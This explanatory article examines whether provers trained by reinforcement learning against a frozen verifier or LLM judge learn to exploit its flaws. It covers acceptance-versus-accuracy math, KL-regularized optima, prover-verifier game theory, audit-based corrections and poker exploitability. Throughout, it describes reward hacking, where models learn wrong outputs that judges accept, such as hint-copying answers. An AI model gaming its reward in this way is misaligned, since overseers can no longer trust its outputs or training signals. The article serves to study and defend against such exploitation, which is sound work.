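# Do Trained Provers Learn to Exploit the Quirks of a Fixed Verifier?

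## What does it mean to train a prover against a fixed verifier?

In machine learning, a verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the output of another system, and a prover is the model that produces that output. The verifier may be a program that compares a number with an answer key, a proof checker that tests every step of a formal proof, or a second language model, called a judge, that reads an answer and gives a verdict. The terms come from complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to neural networks and trained both the prover and the verifier. Often, though, developers freeze an existing verifier and train only the prover, using reinforcement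 learning (training by trial and reward) to make it produce output that the verifier accepts.

A prover trained against a fixed verifier can earn more reward by getting better at the task or by producing a kind of wrong output that the verifier accepts. That kind of output is an exploit, and researchers usually call earning reward this way reward hacking.

Suppose the prover is a model that writes solutions to grade-school math problems. The verifier is a frozen judge that reads each problem and solution, without an answer key, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The prover earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer. Wang (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the prover had to find the total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28,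 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times the size of the prover, accepted the wrong answer.

To catch that mistake, researchers need a gold check, which is a trusted test of correctness separate from the judge. Here it is a comparison with the answer key, and researchers use it to measure the prover but not to train it. This makes the example a little artificial, since anyone who has an answer key could train on it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, did so for math, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them get hacked during large-scale training. But many tasks have no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give open-ended research and summarizing long documents as examples. They chose math as a testbed because there they could see what the judge missed.

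Gold checks have small flaws too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared its gold check with a blind hand audit, and the two agreed on 195 of 200 answers. The other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Most gold checks also test only the final number, so they pass correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

### The training loop

The reinforcement learning itself is a short cycle:

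1. The prover writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. The judge scores each one.
3. The training program works out the average score of the group and how far each answer lies above or below it.
4. The program adjusts the prover's parameters so that the above-average answers become likelier and the below-average ones less likely. Then it moves on to new problems.

The common version of this cycle is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline, whereas earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate one. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. Wang sampled 8 answers to each of 8 problems per step, for at most 250 steps.

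The size of the push on each answer is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prover writes eight answers to the pictures problem and the judge accepts two of them, one that ends in 41 and one that ends in 31. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Both accepted answers get an advantage of roughly +1.7, and the six rejected ones get −0.6. If one of those six also ended in 41 but was clumsily worded, it would still get −0.6, because the formula doesn't use the answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

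The prover receives the verifier's scores but no information about how the verifier produces them. An exploit therefore has to appear among the sampled answers, more or less by chance, before training can reinforce it. If the verifier accepts all eight answers in a group, or none of them, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

In practice, recipes differ in how they reward the prover. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge about each answer eight times and use the share of favorable votes as the reward. Wang turns the judge's preference for "yes" over "no" into a graded reward. Some recipes also penalize the prover for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which restrains both useful and harmful changes.

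### Acceptance and accuracy

The verifier can accept a right answer (a true positive) or a wrong one (a false positive), and it can reject a right answer (a false negative) or a wrong one (a true negative). The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

How often the judge says "correct" then follows from how often the prover is right:

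acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this identity to analyze training against a judge. The identity is true by definition, so it holds for any prover and any yes-or-no verifier at any moment.

Suppose a prover starts with 40% accuracy, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the false-positive rate to 80%, the acceptance rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. The reward rises from 48% to 84%, although the prover solves no more problems than before. The reward would rise by the same amount if the prover's accuracy improved from 40% to about 91% and the judge's error rates stayed the same.

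| Per 100 answers | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 48% |
| After training, accuracy still 40% | 36 | 4 | 48 | 12 | 84% |
| After training, accuracy about 91% | 82 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 84% |

Acceptance alone therefore cannot separate competence from exploitation, however long one watches it.

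A frozen judge's false-positive rate can quadruple during training because the rate depends on the prover's mistakes as well as on the judge. For example, a judge might catch every misread question but miss every slip in the last sum. If a fifth of the prover's wrong answers are slips in the last sum, the false-positive rate is 20%. If training raises that share to four fifths, the rate rises to 80%. A low rate on an untrained prover's answers is therefore weak evidence about how often the same judge will accept wrong answers after training.

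A prover can't learn to exploit every kind of false positive. If a verifier accepted one in five wrong answers at random, no kind of mistake would succeed more often than another, so the prover would have no particular mistake to learn. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the prover can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

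Rearranging the identity brings out something else:

acceptance = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × accuracy

The difference in the brackets determines how much the prover gains from higher accuracy. At the start of the example it is 0.7, so raising accuracy by ten percentage points would raise acceptance by seven. Once the false-positive rate reaches 80%, the difference is 0.1, and the same improvement would raise acceptance by only one point. A prover that has found a good exploit therefore gains little, on average, from solving more problems.

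Zhou points out that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the example, 60% of answers are wrong, and the gap grows from 8 to 44 points. For a prover that is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most 5 points.

In the complexity-theory definitions that Anil and colleagues adopt, a verifier is sound if no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer, and complete if some prover can get it to accept every right answer. Because soundness covers all possible provers, including much stronger ones than today's, a false-positive rate of zero on a sample of answers does not establish it. Anil and colleagues used training against a fixed verifier as a test, freezing their own verifiers and then training the prover further. They add that a verifier can pass this test even if it would accept some wrong proofs, if those proofs are hard to find.

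### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

Training a prover against a fixed verifier is like playing a game against someone who never changes strategy. In game theory, the strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent is called the best response. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might pick rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with a win worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Always playing paper against this player wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.1. Mixing the moves gives a weighted average of these three scores, so it can't beat always playing paper. Always playing paper is therefore a best response to this player, but it would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors.

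A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the only Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Each player then expects 0 points, which is the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the value of the game. Equivalently, it is how much a best response to the strategy gains beyond that value. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, the fixed player's strategy has 0.1, and always playing paper has 1, the maximum.

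So the learner did exactly what it was trained to do and ended up ten times as exploitable as its mildly flawed opponent. The same thing can happen outside a children's game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) compares responses to several flawed opponents, and the most exploitable strategy it shows is the full best response to the least flawed of them.

Rock-paper-scissors is only partly comparable to the game between a prover and a judge, because it is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A prover and a judge whose goal is to accept right answers have conflicting incentives only when the prover's answer is wrong. A best response to a verifier can therefore be completely honest. If the verifier is sound and complete, the prover scores highest by being right every time. Anil and colleagues proved which versions of the prover-verifier game lead to such a verifier.

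The judge in the math example is neither. It rejects a tenth of the right answers, so a flawless solver would be accepted 90% of the time. A prover that repeated one wrong output the judge always accepts would be accepted 100% of the time. The exploit would therefore score higher, entirely because of the judge's false negatives, unless the solver also learned to phrase its right answers in ways the judge accepts. Training may not find the exploit, though, because it reinforces only what the prover happens to sample.

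### What counts as competence and what counts as exploitation

Competence means gains that do not depend on the particular verifier used for the reward. The clearest sign is higher accuracy on the gold check, on problems the prover did not train on. But higher accuracy can also come from consistency. In several of Wang's runs, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose while the accuracy of the prover's single most likely answer hardly moved, so the prover had become more consistent with no detectable gain in what it could solve. Flat accuracy is ambiguous too, because the training recipe may be too short or the model too weak to improve under any reward. Wang therefore repeated the training with the gold label as the reward. Accuracy then rose for the larger of two provers, which points to the verifier as the cause of the flat accuracy. It did not detectably rise for the smaller one,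 so there the verifier may not have been the cause.

When no gold check exists, researchers can test the prover with other verifiers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) scored its trained models with three frontier models from different vendors, none of which had supplied the reward, and cautioned that judges may share biases. Zhou's results support this caution, since wrong answers that had evolved against one judge also fooled judges from other model families. Gains that vanish under a new judge strongly suggest that the prover learned the old judge's quirks, but gains that survive are much weaker evidence of competence than gains on a gold check. In games, the corresponding test is to play the trained agent against opponents it has never met, or to compute its exploitability if the game is small enough.

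Exploitation means that training has made some kind of wrong but accepted output more frequent. For each suspicious pattern, such as an answer that is only an opening brace, Lyu and colleagues track the share of all outputs that show the pattern, fail the gold check and pass the judge. They record an exploit when that share has risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Wang instead divides the rise in the false-positive rate by the largest rise possible. In the worked example, the rate rose from 20% to 80%, which is 60 of a possible 80 points, or a "fooled fraction" of 0.75.

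The false-positive rate can mislead when accuracy rises. In the earlier example, the prover starts with 60 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts 12 and rejects 48. If the prover learns to solve 40 of the problems where the judge had caught its mistakes, and nothing else changes, 20 wrong answers remain and the judge still accepts 12. The false-positive rate has tripled to 60% and the fooled fraction is 0.5, but the prover has only become better at math. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is still 12%, so it is the safer number to watch.

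A prover can become more accurate and better at exploiting the verifier in the same run. Suppose the verifier always accepts 90% of correct answers. If accuracy rises from 40% to 55% while the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, acceptance rises from 48% to 76.5%. Out of every hundred problems, the prover solves 15 more, but the number of wrong answers the verifier accepts also rises from 12 to 27. The balance between improvement and exploitation can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" for when true performance stalls while the reward keeps rising, and "divergence" for when true performance falls instead. When Kenton and colleagues trained a prover alone against a frozen judge, accuracy climbed and then declined, while the reward rose throughout. They could see the peak because they had the answer key, and a developer without one would not know when to stop training.

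## When does theory say a fixed verifier is enough?

A fixed verifier is enough when it is sound on everything the prover can produce, meaning that it rejects every wrong answer the prover might write. The prover can then raise its reward only by being right more often, or by phrasing its right answers in ways the verifier is more likely to accept. This holds for any training method. But soundness doesn't guarantee progress, since a verifier that rejects everything is also sound.

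A verifier that is sound on everything one prover can produce may still not be sound against all provers. For example, it might be safe to use with a small model that never finds an output that fools it. But training changes what the prover writes, so developers can rarely confirm even this weaker kind of soundness in advance. Most verifiers lack it, so what matters for them is the share of the prover's output that ends up supporting wrong answers.

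### Where training leads if the verifier makes mistakes

A standard idealization gives a simple answer. Let π0(z|x) be the probability that the untrained prover gives answer z to problem x, and let r(x,z) be the reward for that answer. These probabilities together make up the starting policy. Suppose training finds the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

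Σ π(z|x) · r(x,z) − β · Σ π(z|x) · log[π(z|x) / π0(z|x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help. The quantity r(x,z) − β · log[π(z|x) / π0(z|x)] must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

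π*(z|x) ∝ π0(z|x) · exp(r(x,z)/β)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for a single training step, with the current policy in place of the starting one.

If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the formula multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weights of rejected answers unchanged. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, the probability of a rejected answer goes to zero and the accepted answers keep their original proportions, which gives the starting policy conditioned on acceptance. One could get the same distribution without training by sampling the original model and discarding the answers the verifier rejects.

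Suppose 30% of the prover's answers to a problem are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the starting output, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After training, accuracy is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, which is more than twice the starting accuracy even though the verifier is far from sound.

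The result can be worse on a harder problem. Suppose 2% of the untrained prover's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 4% are one common wrong answer in various wordings, and the verifier accepts 60% of those. It rejects every other wrong answer. Accepted right answers are then 1.8% of the starting total and accepted wrong answers are 2.4%, so the wrong answer makes up 2.4/4.2, or 57%, of the trained prover's output. Accuracy has still risen from 2% to 43%, but the verifier now accepts every answer, and most of them are wrong. Its false-positive rate on the untrained prover was only about 2.4%, which most people would call excellent. The rate was that low because most of the wrong answers were easy to reject.

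In both cases, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by the verifier's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Final accuracy also depends on starting accuracy, so training against the same verifier can produce high accuracy on easy problems and low accuracy on hard ones.

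Graded scores are more dangerous than accept/reject rewards. If a wrong answer scores 0.95 and a right one 0.90, the formula multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one by exp(0.05/β). Suppose the right answer starts out a thousand times as common. With β = 0.01 the factor is about 148, and the right answer is still roughly seven times as common. With β = 0.005 the factor is about 22,000, and the wrong answer becomes about 22 times as common as the right one. As β goes to zero, so does the probability of the right answer. Accept/reject rewards would have given both answers the same score, so the right answer would have stayed a thousand times as common.

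### Random errors and fixed blind spots

The first two examples assume the verifier always gives the same verdict on a given answer. Suppose instead it errs at random, accepting any right answer with 90% probability each time and any wrong one with 20%. The average reward is then 0.9 for every right answer and 0.2 for every wrong one. As β approaches zero, the first prover reaches 100% accuracy instead of 66%, although the verifier's error rates are the same.

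Rad and colleagues analyze this random case for GRPO without the penalty. The outcome depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, and when J is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate. Errors that leave J positive only slow learning. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. In their experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with simulated verifier errors, the model went from improving to declining at J = 0, as predicted.

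Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report similar tolerance in a larger model. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of answers. Inverting a group exactly reverses its advantages, so doing this with probability p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p. The average keeps the correct sign as long as p is below one half. At rates up to 20%, the average score on clean tests stayed within about one percentage point of normal training. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. The confidence intervals allow for somewhat larger losses.

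These results provide little evidence about exploits, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the prover was given a problem, and they state that the experiments do not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the outcome depended heavily on the model. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each model verifier's result comes from one run, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made.

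### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach. One reason is that the formula treats each problem separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit rewarded on one problem can spread to others.

Even on a single problem, gradient ascent doesn't preserve the proportions among accepted answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out a case with three possible answers, one of which is right, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. Each step raises the underlying score of an accepted answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one makes up a growing share of accepted answers. If their equations start from the hard problem above, with 1.8% for the right answer and 2.4% for the wrong one, the wrong answer makes up about 92% of accepted answers by the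 time acceptance reaches 99%, compared with 57% under conditioning. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original proportions, but its effect weakens as β shrinks.

Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern among right answers. When a problem has several correct solution paths, their model of GRPO converges on whichever was most common at the start. If a verifier always accepts a certain wrong answer, that answer earns the same reward as a right one, so the same mathematics applies.

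Limited exploration can keep a prover from finding exploits, but also from finding right answers. The formula gives weight even to accepted answers so rare that the prover never samples them. Wang's longest runs drew 16,000 answers in total, so an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would have had less than a 2% chance of appearing even once, unless training on other answers had made it likelier. But Rad and colleagues show that if the prover never solves a problem, its accuracy on that problem stays at zero.

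### Which player should move first?

So far the verifier has been whatever the developer happened to have. Anil and colleagues asked which games would produce a good one.

In their game, the prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends a message, and the verifier reads both and answers. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer, so it does best by being right. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the truth is. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

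A player moves by settling on a strategy, which for a neural network means a set of weights. The question can come before, between or after the two players' moves, and the players can also move at the same time. That makes eight possible orders:

| Order of play | Do equilibria match sound and complete verifiers? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Nothing |
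| Both players together, question | Only partly | The players can get stuck ignoring each other |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Question, both players together | No | The verifier memorizes the answer |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | The verifier memorizes the answer |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | The verifier memorizes the answer |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | The verifier memorizes the answer |

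The last four orders fail because a verifier that receives the question before choosing a strategy can adopt "always give this answer" and never learn to check anything.

When the prover moves first and the question comes last, the verifier adapts to whatever the prover does. Anil and colleagues give an example in which the true answer is "yes" half the time. The prover can always send either the true answer or the same meaningless symbol. If it commits to the truth, the verifier learns to rely on the messages and answers "no" with certainty half the time, which gives the prover an infinite loss. With the meaningless symbol, the verifier can do no better than 50–50, and the prover's loss is only one bit. The prover therefore does best by sending no information, a strategy the paper calls "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

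Anil and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when it forms a sound and complete proof system. This holds because the verifier has to allow for the prover's best response. If the verifier would accept some false proof, the prover will use it, and the verifier's loss will be above zero. A sound and complete verifier would have a loss of zero, so a flawed one can't be the best choice. Conversely, once the verifier is sound and complete and the prover sends good proofs, neither can improve. The theorem assumes that the available strategies include a sound and complete verifier and a prover that can satisfy it. For a judge of open-ended research, nobody knows whether such a verifier exists.

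If both players move at once, every sound and complete system is still a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. For example, the verifier may ignore all messages while the prover sends nonsense. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because a good proof has no effect on a verifier that doesn't read it.

Training a prover against a frozen verifier is the second move of a verifier-first game, and choosing the verifier is the first. The training is safe only if the verifier was chosen for how well it withstands a prover that searches for its weaknesses. Having a low error rate on a sample of ordinary answers is a different test, which the verifier in the hard-problem example would probably have passed, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%.

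### Freezing the verifier as a test

Anil and colleagues tested this on two small tasks. In the first, the verifier must determine whether a bit is 0 or 1, and the prover tries to make it answer 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which is one of 16 symbols. The prover isn't allowed to send the symbol "1" when the bit is 0, so that symbol proves that the bit is 1. In the second task, the prover sees a 10-by-10 image containing a red or blue plus sign and argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover's message can direct it to a location.

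They trained one set of verifiers in the game and another with provers that always tried to help the verifier answer correctly. For the game, they used alternating updates and looked for a Nash equilibrium, because verifier-first equilibria take a lot of computation to find. They then froze each verifier and attacked it by training the prover for another 500 steps and, separately, by optimizing the messages directly.

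The verifiers from the game had a reported precision of 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, where the attack optimized messages about the images. The verifiers trained with helpful provers scored 0.0 in every test. All of them had perfect recall, meaning that they accepted every true "yes". Precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly "yes", so the 0.0 can't be precision, because a verifier that accepts everything would score 0.5 on a balanced set of questions. The captions call the measure specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, which fits the scores. The verifiers trained with helpful provers had learned to believe an honest partner, and they accepted every false claim once the prover started trying to fool them.

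We should discount the good scores somewhat. On the bit task, training continued until the frozen verifier reached perfect precision and recall, so the stopping rule partly explains the perfect result. On the image task, the paper reports the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, and performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiments show that the game can produce a robust verifier for a tiny problem, but not how reliably.

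### Verifiers that are allowed some error

The theorem is also limited to verifiers that are never fooled, whereas the interactive proofs of complexity theory allow some error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a system is valid if its worst-case probability of rejecting a true claim and its worst-case probability of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Repetition can shrink these errors. For example, suppose a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts any false one with probability at most 5/8. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept a false claim ten times in a row less than 1% of the time.

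When errors are allowed, equilibria and valid proof systems no longer match. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a valid system with exactly those error rates in which the prover can still gain by switching to more misleading messages, so the system is not an equilibrium. Average loss is also a poor measure of safety. A verifier that handles 97% of questions perfectly can have a very low average loss while accepting every false claim among the other 3%.

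To fix this, they score both players on the worst question instead of the average one, and let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. They prove that a system is then valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. Nobody can measure the worst case from a finite sample without further assumptions, so they suggest adding an adversary that searches for the hardest questions.

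Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments used simpler training than the theory calls for. In one, GPT-4o tried to persuade the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs were correct, though half contained a subtle bug. Training both models with the multi-round protocol improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. Most protocols reduced that number, but none eliminated it.

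### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Moya and colleagues return to the case where the first move went badly and the verifier stays as it is. They assume that it accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q). They study gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Under it, p can never fall, and accuracy changes at the rate

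(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q)

The reward therefore rises while accuracy falls exactly when the second term is larger than the first. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of the accepted answers are wrong, so accuracy is 42%. If acceptance rises to 70% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 35%, accuracy improves to 45.5%. If that share rises to 45% instead, accuracy drops to 38.5%, even though the reward rises by the same amount.

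What makes q grow? For each group of answers, let s be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues show that the odds of a wrong answer among the accepted ones increase when

(s_wrong − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + q · ‖s_wrong − s_right‖² > 0

Here s_wrong refers to wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so exploits tend to reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors accepted wrong answers over right ones. This could happen if, for example, confident wording were more common in right answers than in rejected ones, and more common still in the exploit.

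The condition was tested in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which each choice earns an immediate reward. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Keeping the starting share at 30% and changing only the features of the rejected answers prevented the decline. So a developer couldn't predict the outcome from the verifier's error rates alone, even if they knew them exactly.

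The developer also can't find out by watching the training run. Suppose the prover gives two kinds of accepted answers, A and B. If A is right and B is wrong, training produces the same answers, rewards and updates as it would if B were right and A wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record is guaranteed to tell the two cases apart, and that no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without sacrificing right answers. A KL penalty has the same limitation. It limits how far the prover can move from its starting policy, and therefore how much accepted errors can increase, but it doesn't determine whether the prover moves toward them. Knowledge of the task can distinguish the two cases, because the proof covers only methods with no information about correctness beyond the verifier.

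### Correcting the prover with audits

Audits supply that information. Moya and colleagues propose a method called projected audit correction, in which someone checks some of the accepted answers against the truth. The training program then estimates which parameter change would make the wrong ones less likely, removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. Because the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, at least for small steps, any probability it takes from accepted wrong answers goes to accepted right ones. The guarantee requires that the audits cover all the accepted errors the prover produces and that the correction outweighs the effect of the verifier's reward.

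In the bandit, the method reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy throughout. Without the projection step, the correction at first reduced accuracy as well as accepted errors. With few audits, many errors remained.

The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on demonstrations, some of which copied the hint. The test therefore shows how an exploit grows once the prover has learned it, but not how a prover discovers one.

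At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the answers to test problems, and 30.5% of all answers were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with no KL penalty and only 320 sampled answers, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% of all answers were right. Conditioning the starting policy on acceptance would have given an accuracy of 44%. The actual result is much closer to the winner-take-all behavior of the three-answer example.

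| Training method | Accepted answers audited | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 98.4% |
| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% |

The projection step, which is the main theoretical contribution, made no difference to the final result, but it did speed up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of problems was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without. Most of the benefit came from the audits, and auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only about 72 checks per run. These audits were easy and always correct because a program could compute the right digits. On a task that needs a judge, each audit would require a slower check that is more trustworthy than the judge.

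## What does poker show about exploiting a fixed strategy?

Researchers usually can't compute how much the best possible prover would gain from a frozen judge's mistakes. For some poker programs, they can compute the equivalent number almost exactly. They have also measured how well strategies built to beat one program do against others.

Most of this work uses heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages. Over four rounds of betting, the players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot. Limit hold'em fixes the bet sizes, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips.

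If the players take turns as dealer, the value of the game is zero, so the amount a strategy loses to a best response measures its flaws. Researchers count losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Someone who folds every hand loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one otherwise, for an average of 750 mbb. Strong professionals aim to win about 50 mbb.

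Luck makes such small differences hard to see in actual play. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) estimates that a player with an edge of 10 mbb would need over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. An exact best-response calculation avoids this problem because it averages over every possible deal.

### Computing a best response

Suppose the pot holds 4 chips in the last round and the opponent bets 1 more. The exploiter has a middling hand that beats any bluff and loses to any strong hand. Before betting, the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one. Its fixed strategy bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones, so a third of its bets are bluffs. Calling wins 5 chips against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 1 = 1 chip. Folding gains nothing, so the best response always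 calls. If the opponent bluffed with only 5% of its weak hands, calling would lose about 0.7 chips on average and the best response would always fold. Calling and folding do equally well when the opponent bluffs with 20% of its weak hands.

A full calculation does this for every decision in the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the standard method as a walk through the game tree, with the opponent's probabilities held constant:

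1. On the way down, the program tracks how likely the opponent is to reach each point with each hand it might hold.
2. Where a hand of poker ends, the program weights the possible payoffs by those probabilities.
3. On the way back up, it takes the highest value at each of the exploiter's decisions. Where the opponent or the deck decides, it adds up the values of the branches.

The value that arrives at the top is the most that any strategy can win from this opponent on average.

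Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut the computation to 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. Much of the saving came from stepping through only the public events (the bets and face-up cards) and evaluating all possible private hands together. Shortcuts like this are not enough for no-limit hold'em, which can have over 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in the limit game.

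### Good results against ordinary opponents

The exact calculations showed that match results had been a poor guide to the worst case. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 limit competition, had an exploitability of 300 mbb. Of the six other programs that Johanson and colleagues measured, four lost to Rockhopper by less than 10 mbb, yet their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399 mbb. PULPO, the most exploitable of the four, won the event that ranked entrants by total winnings, because its designers had accepted more risk to win more from weak opponents.

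Many of the weaknesses came from how the programs learned to play. The full game was too large to solve, so researchers solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical. In one test, the solver's strategy kept improving in the small game, but its exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose again. Similarly, the accuracy of the prover that Kenton and colleagues trained peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising.

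*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, extending a 2015 paper) describes Cepheus, a poker strategy that opponents can barely exploit. Computing it took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. A best response to Cepheus wins an average of only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, so someone who played it 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

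They then matched Cepheus against older programs:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) | Loss to a best response (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 | 298.1 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The losses to Cepheus have a margin of error of 2 to 3 mbb. Hyperborean 2009 did about as well as the previous year's version against Cepheus, or better, yet it was 65% more exploitable. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, even though a best response to it would have won more than four times what a professional aims to win.

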